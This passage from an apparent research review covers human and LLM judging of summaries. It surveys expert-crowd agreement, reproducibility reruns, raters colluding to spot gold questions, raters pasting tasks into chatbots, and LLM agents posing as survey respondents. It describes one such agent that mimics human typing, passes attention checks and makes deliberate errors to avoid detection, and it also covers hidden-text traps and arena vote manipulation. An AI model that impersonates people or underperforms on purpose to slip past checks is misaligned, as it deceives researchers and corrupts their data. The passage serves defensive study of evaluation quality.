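The recruits' agreement with the experts appears poor, but the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for their correlation runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true value could be strongly negative or fairly good. GPT-4's interval, 0.41 to 0.96, overlaps with it. The study does establish that the recruits were consistent, but the researchers conclude that this kind of recruitment needs a separate test of correctness.

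Clark and colleagues found that higher agreement could accompany lower accuracy in data where the right answers were certain. Among people who judged stories, those given written advice agreed most, with an alpha of 0.11, and were right 50% of the time. Those shown practice texts had an alpha of only 0.06 but were right 57% of the time.

Language models can be consistent with one another for the wrong reasons too. In Wu and Aji's experiment with deliberately flawed answers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, but only 0.09 and 0.14 with the experts. The crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.08. Agreement with experts wasn't a perfect measure of correctness either, since the experts didn't check every fact. The Elo scores give a more direct test, because the researchers knew which answers contained errors. They imply the following chances that a correct answer would beat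 one of the same length with several major factual errors:

| Judge | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|
| Crowd | 59% |
| Experts | 83% |
| Claude-1 | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 97% |

GPT-4 had written all the answers, including the flawed ones, which may have helped it. It also scored long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and ranked answers with poor grammar below answers with major factual errors.

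### Long and technical answers

Those answers were about 100 words long and covered everyday subjects such as coping with stress. Current systems write long reports on specialized topics, where a false claim may look like a true one. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten scholars assessed AI answers to questions in their own fields. All ten found some kind of incorrect answer, and five worried about plausible statements that would mislead a non-expert.

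Specialists miss many of these errors as well. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check claims in long AI-written reports. Each expert proposed research questions in an area where they had published, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden gold questions. The experts got 60.8% of these right, even though they knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

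The experts would have scored higher by rejecting every claim. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 gold claims, so an expert who rejected them all would have scored 84%. The experts made about 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the mistakes were false claims they accepted.

The experts did much better when they had an argument to examine. An AI agent based on GPT-4.1 checked the same claims and, where it disagreed with the current answer, gave its verdict with evidence. The expert then decided which case was stronger. The agent alone was right on about 73% of the gold claims, and the experts' revised answers were right on 80%. Experts corrected 32 of the 40 answers that they had wrong and the agent had right, and changed only 4 of the 23 that they had right and the agent had wrong. After two more rounds with stronger agents, accuracy reached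 90.9%.

Some of the gain may come from rechecking disputed claims, regardless of what the agent wrote. But the three extra rounds together took only about a third of the experts' total time.

The best agent, based on GPT-5, matched 87.2% of the final answers on the whole test set. The comparison favors this agent because experts had settled those answers partly by reading arguments from versions of it. Even so, Huang and colleagues' results are evidence against treating one expert's unaided verdict as the truth when testing an LLM judge.

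Model judges also make mistakes on technical text. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with medical experts on open-ended exam answers and found a kappa of 0.65. The experts tended to object to errors that mattered clinically. The model relied more on word overlap with the reference, as ROUGE does to a greater degree, and often missed errors on points the reference didn't cover.

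When there is no answer key, researchers usually check whether a model agrees with experts as much as the experts agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and five experts compared ten pairs of reports produced by automated research systems. The model matched the experts' majority on eight pairs and agreed with individual experts more often than they agreed with each other. With only ten pairs, a judge choosing at random would match the majority on at least eight about 5% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes existing studies of model judges on long texts as fragmented and often limited in scale.

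*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, compared a model's scores with a crowd's. On Prolific, 468 people scored 900 responses, with about five people per response and attention checks throughout. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the crowd's average score at an alpha of 0.58, while individual raters agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. The model was therefore a better guide to the crowd's average opinion than a typical rater was.

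When the researchers looked at cases where o3 and the crowd differed, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that raters may have lacked time or knowledge. But they had written the instructions for both, and a model may simply follow their intentions more closely than people do. That would help in predicting what the researchers would think, but not what users think.

Hiring self-declared experts from a crowd platform may not make judgments more accurate. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Native speakers on Prolific who declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69.0%. Local students who had a background in English but weren't native speakers scored 80.8%. This is probably because people on Prolific took "expertise in English" to mean speaking it well. A company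 that needs lawyers or doctors should test their legal or medical knowledge rather than rely on a profile setting.

### Whether the results can be repeated

If a rating measures something real about the texts, new raters should reach roughly the same result. The ReproHum project tests this by rerunning published human evaluations. The plan is for more than 50 reruns with 20 partner laboratories, according to *ReproHum*, a description from the Spanish research center CiTIUS.

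Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, estimate that other researchers could rerun only about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with help from the original team, whom they emailed up to three times per paper. In the experiments they could examine closely, they found reporting mistakes, faulty scripts and cases where researchers had intervened by hand while the experiment was running. Newer papers still leave out many details, and the median paper that Mei and colleagues read gave 7 of the 20 on their checklist.

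Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, collected eight new reruns. Since a company like the one comparing X and Y mainly wants to know which system is better, the most useful figure is how many pairs of systems finished in the same order both times. Pure chance would preserve about half:

| What the raters judged | Pairs in the same order |
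|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 6 of 6 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 of 15 |
| Errors in definitions of scientific terms | 1 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries, first rerun | 1 of 1 |
| Overall quality of summaries, second rerun | 0 of 1 |

Scores can change a lot without changing the ranking. In the readability study, one system's average fell from 4.71 to 3.85, but the other two systems' averages also fell and the ranking stayed the same. Comparing X's score with one from an older study is therefore riskier for the company than comparing X with Y in the same study.

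The scientific definitions had the worst results in the rerun, which fits the evidence on technical text. In the original study, both raters found errors in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of another's and 67% of the third's. In the rerun, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. Raters could search the internet both times, but the second pair found no real difference between the systems. In the sentence study, the system that originally came first with 90 points out of 100 came last in the rerun with 46.

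These evaluations had between two and seven raters each, so a single unusual rater could change the outcome more easily than in a large crowd. The most successful rerun had raters choose the best and worst of four summaries. This format may have helped in the same way as best-worst scaling does elsewhere, but one study is weak evidence.

Results from individual laboratories are equally mixed. Arvan and Parde, in *ReproHum*, reran a study of whether paraphrases kept their meaning and found strong agreement with the original ranking. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, couldn't reproduce a study of fluency. They couldn't tell which difference between the studies was responsible, because they had limited information about the original and no access to its pool of raters or their individual answers.

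When two reruns contradict each other, Belz and colleagues now have several language models do the same evaluation. The models' results usually match one rerun much better than the other, which the researchers take as a sign that it is more accurate. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models share many of their errors, as Kohli's nine judges did.

### Crowd or experts, by the question

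Ordinary readers are the right judges of a question such as "Which summary would you rather read?" if they are the people the company serves. An editor's preference is then useful only as a prediction of theirs. Crowds can also supply the dozens of readers needed to see how opinion divides, including people of different ages and from different countries. Arena's millions of votes let researchers learn things about users' preferences that they couldn't learn from a panel of five professors.

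Disagreement among crowd workers can help identify ambiguous texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* measured how divided crowd workers were on each text, with higher scores meaning more division. The score was 0.24 on texts where language models' labels were unanimous or nearly so, and 0.38 where they differed most. It was 0.27 where the original human coders had agreed and 0.37 where they had split. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the texts rather than from careless workers, so a company that discarded every divided item would lose the most ambiguous ones.

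How well a crowd answers factual questions depends on what the raters need to know. Anyone who reads the bridge article can see whether the council approved the project, so a crowd screened with planted errors should do well, and extra raters will make up for lapses in attention. If each rater independently overlooks 20% of errors this way, the majority of five overlooks only 6%. But if a fifth of the errors in a summary of a court ruling are ones that only someone with legal training would recognize, a crowd without that training will miss them however many raters the company hires.

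For such texts, the company needs lawyers, and the results from *DeepFact* suggest that they should assess a model's objections instead of trying to find every error alone. This is expensive, as the *DeepFact* benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. Karpinska and her coauthors found a modest price difference, but they studied short stories that any English teacher can mark.

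Questions of craft, such as which summary is better organized, fall in between. Experts notice more and can explain their reasons, but they don't share one standard. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that evaluations should describe expert disagreement on subjective questions, not just treat it as noise to remove. The three teachers' scores for likability fit that view. Neither a single expert nor a single reader should settle such questions.

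The company can use a small number of expert judgments to check many crowd judgments. Suppose a lawyer reviews 50 of the summaries, and the crowd's majority matches the lawyer's verdict on 40. The crowd's true rate of agreement with the lawyer is then probably between 67% and 89%. The lawyer's sample should include summaries on which the crowd was unanimous, because errors that every rater shares don't show up as disagreement in the votes.

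## Collusion, bots and AI-written answers

A gold score is informative only if the rater answers the gold questions unaided and can't tell which ones they are. Raters who compare the questions they have seen can often identify the gold ones, and anyone with a chatbot can get help with every gold question.

### Spotting gold by counting

Raters can identify gold questions without the answer key by sharing which pairs they have seen. On the X and Y task, each ordinary pair goes to five raters, while the same gold pairs go to many more, so any pair that six raters have seen must be gold.

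Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, designed a browser plug-in that helps raters identify gold questions automatically. It turns each question on the page into a short fingerprint and sends this to a shared server, which counts how often each fingerprint has appeared and flags the questions that are probably gold. Similar questions get similar fingerprints, so the server can also group programmatic gold questions that differ only in a number or a name. Raters never share their names or answers.

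The scheme works because gold questions are expensive, so requesters write far fewer of them than ordinary questions. The researchers modeled a job with CrowdFlower's default settings, 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones. After 50 raters had used the plug-in, it would recognize a gold question more than 99.9% of the time, even if each rater had done only one page of work after the entry quiz.

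A larger gold set makes the counting harder. Suppose 50 raters each judge 20 of the company's pairs and answer 12 gold questions, 10 in the quiz and 2 during the work. That makes 600 showings of gold pairs. If the platform picks each rater's 12 at random from a set of G, each gold pair appears 600/G times on average, and the chance of more than five showings follows from the binomial formula:

| Gold pairs in the set | Average showings of each | Chance of more than five |
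|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | Over 99.9% |
| 40 | 15 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 6 | 56% |
| 200 | 3 | 8% |

With 200 gold pairs, simple counting mostly fails, but the company has then written as many test questions as it has real ones.

Checco and his coauthors also replayed the logs of two real jobs in which people classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that everyone used the plug-in and spent time only on the questions it marked. In the first job, if gold questions were scarce or each ordinary question needed few judgments, raters could eventually finish in a fifth of the usual time and still stay above the 70% accuracy threshold. In the second, raters saved about half their time. If only one rater in ten had colluded, raters would have saved almost no time.

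Real people behaved better than the simulated ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), the same researchers asked 244 raters whether customer reviews mentioned a problem with a garment's size or fit. Raters whose plug-in marked every gold question spent longer on those questions but didn't neglect the others. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for raters without the plug-in. When the plug-in missed a third of the gold questions and was unsure about another third, it made no measurable difference. But these raters knew the requester had supplied the plug-in, so they may have been more careful than people using it in secret.

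### Which defenses against collusion help

Enlarging the gold set works but is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the first job. Collecting more judgments on each ordinary question helped only a little.

Keeping fewer raters for longer reduces how often gold pairs are shown. If 10 raters each judge 100 of the company's pairs and answer 20 gold questions, the platform shows gold pairs only 200 times instead of 600. With a set of 40, each gold pair appears five times on average, as often as an ordinary pair, and the chance that a given gold pair is shown a sixth time drops from 99.9% to 38%. A cap on how much work each rater can do therefore makes this attack easier, because it brings in more raters and every newcomer takes the quiz. The company may still want a cap, because ten people are a narrow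 sample of readers' tastes.

In their first paper, Checco and colleagues suggested choosing gold questions unevenly. When they tested a version that always served the least-seen question, raters' accuracy changed by less than 2.5%, which was not significant. They think the ideal solution is to use new gold questions with sufficiently different wording, but they did not test this.

The company can also compare each rater's score on gold questions with how often they agree with others on ordinary pairs. Someone who answers gold questions carefully and guesses on the rest will show a large gap. Colluding raters could hide the gap by agreeing to pick the first summary whenever a pair isn't gold. But if the company shows pairs in both orders, it can catch them by counting how often each rater picks the first summary.

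Some survey takers collude. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found social networks where people traded advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reported an early measurement of AI use by crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and got 46 distinct summaries. To identify AI-written ones, they trained a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and summaries ChatGPT had written for the same task. It labeled 46% of the new summaries as AI-written, or 33% counting only those it rated at least 98% likely to be. With so few summaries,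 the 95% intervals were wide, at 31% to 61% and 20% to 45%. Keystroke records supported the classifier, which labeled as human-written all five summaries that people had typed without pasting.

A few weeks later, a larger team repeated the task with 161 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro's *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes a further experiment with 720 people. The team asked some raters not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy it. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. However, the summaries from raters who were asked directly kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

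Summarizing is unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot, so these figures can't be generalized to all crowd work. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use directly instead of inferring it from the text. They matched donated chat histories from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, by time, to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and the classifications agreed well with human checks of 100 submissions (kappa = 0.76).

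About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1.0% of submissions, and that share did not rise over the three years. The 5% of workers who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see, though the rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

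A company that collects choices between summaries should not assume that its rate of assisted submissions will be as low as 1%. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended questions. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid studies. A rater on the X and Y task has to read an article and two summaries, and can paste all three into a chatbot in seconds.

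Rates of AI use also depend on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI and adding technical barriers reduced its use but did not necessarily improve the data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who collect free text reported seeing AI-written answers.

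### Automated respondents

A program can also complete the whole task without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The program gave each simulated person an age, income, education and home state, kept track of earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with occasional typos. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, including reading comprehension tests. It also refused nearly 98% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

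Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that it is much easier for a program to complete one survey from a link than to keep an account on a managed platform. The account would need a believable history, and the program would have to get past checks on devices and on patterns across many studies. They also criticize Westwood for withholding the program's code. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between completing a survey and keeping an account is sound, and Westwood's experiments did not test the latter.

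Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how many respondents on seven platforms looked automated. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five tests that caught many agents and almost no people. These included checks for unnatural typing and for instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five:

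| Source | Respondents | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person. Some failures on every platform may also have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. Even so, on a question about whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys, removing the suspect answers lowered the average score on Mechanical Turk from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the average for people tested in person.

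Prolific funded its own study, which reached a more optimistic conclusion. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector marked fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers as probably automated, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't check these results because Prolific hasn't released the tool.

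The responses that Prolific's detector caught were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts. Language models did better than people on nearly all the study's quality measures, so a requester who screens for careful answers would accept theirs.

### How a model earns a high trust weight

Language models are likely to do well on many gold questions. A current model would easily answer the company's good gold pair, in which one summary says the council rejected the bridge when it had in fact approved it. A rater who pastes every pair into a chatbot will therefore pass the quiz and earn a high trust weight, and the company will treat the chatbot's preferences as those of an especially reliable person.

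Suppose honest raters get 80% of the gold pairs right and raters who use a model get 97%. Their log-odds weights are 1.39 and 3.48. If two of the five raters on a pair use the same model and get the same answer, their combined weight is 6.95. The three honest raters have a combined weight of only 4.16, so the model's answer is chosen even if all three disagree with it.

Now suppose that on pairs that differ only in style, people prefer X 60% of the time but the model picks X only 20% of the time. If one rater in ten uses the model, the results are:

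| Weighting | Model users' share of the total weight | X's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 56% |
| Appen's rule (accuracy) | 12% | 55% |
| Log-odds | 22% | 51% |

The log-odds rule is the most harmful here because it gives the most extra weight to high gold scores. Methods that estimate trust from agreement are also at risk if raters who use the same model make similar choices. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro found this kind of similarity in text, with AI-written summaries resembling one another more than human-written ones did.

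Excluding raters with suspiciously perfect scores would remove some careful people and miss programs that make deliberate mistakes. When Westwood's program played people who hadn't finished high school, it got 30% of US state capitals right, compared with 95.5% when it played people with postgraduate degrees.

How much AI-written answers matter depends on the question. If the company asks which summary contains a factual error, a good model may catch errors that people miss. Those answers would still be useful, though the company could get them more cheaply by querying a model directly. If the company asks which summary people would rather read, the model's answer is at best a prediction of their preference.

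Raters' use of AI is especially misleading when their ratings are meant to test an LLM judge. Suppose a judge matches unaided people on 75% of pairs, but a fifth of the "human" ratings come from raters who submitted the same model's answer. If the model always repeats its choice, the measured agreement rises to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100% = 80%, because a fifth of the ratings compare the model with itself.

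### Coordinated votes in public arenas

Hiding the models' names makes it harder for arena visitors to vote for a favorite. But a developer knows how its own model writes and could recruit people to recognize the model's answers and vote for them.

If a model has won half of 10,000 comparisons against equally strong rivals, 300 dishonest votes for it would raise its win rate to 51.5% and its Elo rating by about 10 points. That is enough to pass several rivals if the top models are only a point or two apart. But voters don't choose which models they get. If 100 models appear equally often, each is in 2% of comparisons, so a colluding group would have to judge about 15,000 comparisons to see its model 300 times.

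If the votes are spread over 300 accounts, each account casts 50, and only one of those is dishonest. Arena's filter for unusual voting patterns should catch someone who votes the same way hundreds of times, but probably not someone who votes honestly 49 times out of 50. Arena would have to look for links between the accounts, such as shared devices or similar prompts. Gold questions would not help either, because these voters can judge answers correctly.

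### What each defense can establish

No single check proves that a person read the summaries and made the choice:

| Defense | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A real person opened the account | Who or what is answering now |
| Behavior log | Typing, pasting and timing look human | Whether the rater used a chatbot on another device |
| Invited panel | A rater has done good work over many tasks | Whether that rater has since started using a model |
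| Supervised session | The person answered without help | Whether a small group resembles the company's readers |

Identity checks limit how many accounts one operator can run, and a program that earns a dollar or two per survey has to complete many of them to be worth the trouble. In the study of seven platforms, an agent whose designer knew all the detection tests in advance was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid only $1. Identity checks are weaker against people who sell or lend their accounts.

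Behavior logs are the most promising way to detect automation during a task. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that programs imitating a whole person pushed the performance of text-only detectors toward chance but still left traces in their behavior. Typing was also the best single test in the study of seven platforms. Raters who compare summaries only click, so the company would need to ask for a typed reason on some pairs. It should record pasting rather than block it, because blocking removes the evidence. Pasting is only a warning sign, though. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, and some may have been moving their own text.

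Audio and video checks can also help for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of people on Prolific passed a video check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Westwood's program could already transcribe a video's sound and describe its images, so the company should expect to replace these checks regularly.

An invited panel makes sense because a few people account for most of the AI use. In the Prolific data, leaving out the top 5% of users would have cut the rate from 1.0% to 0.4%. A requester can't see raters' chat histories, but it can collect warning signs about each rater over many tasks and invite back those with clean records. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms do this across studies. Raters currently risk little by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60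 in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

Supervised sessions give the strongest evidence but are too expensive for 1,000 judgments, so the company could use them to check the online crowd. It could have some readers compare summaries in person, without phones or other browser windows, and give the same pairs to the crowd. It would need about 230 independent judgments from each group to measure the difference in their preferences to within 9 percentage points. If the supervised readers prefer X clearly more often than the crowd does, AI use is one possible reason, but the two groups may also have different tastes. Recruiting both groups from the same panel and assigning people to them at random would make a difference in tastes less likely.
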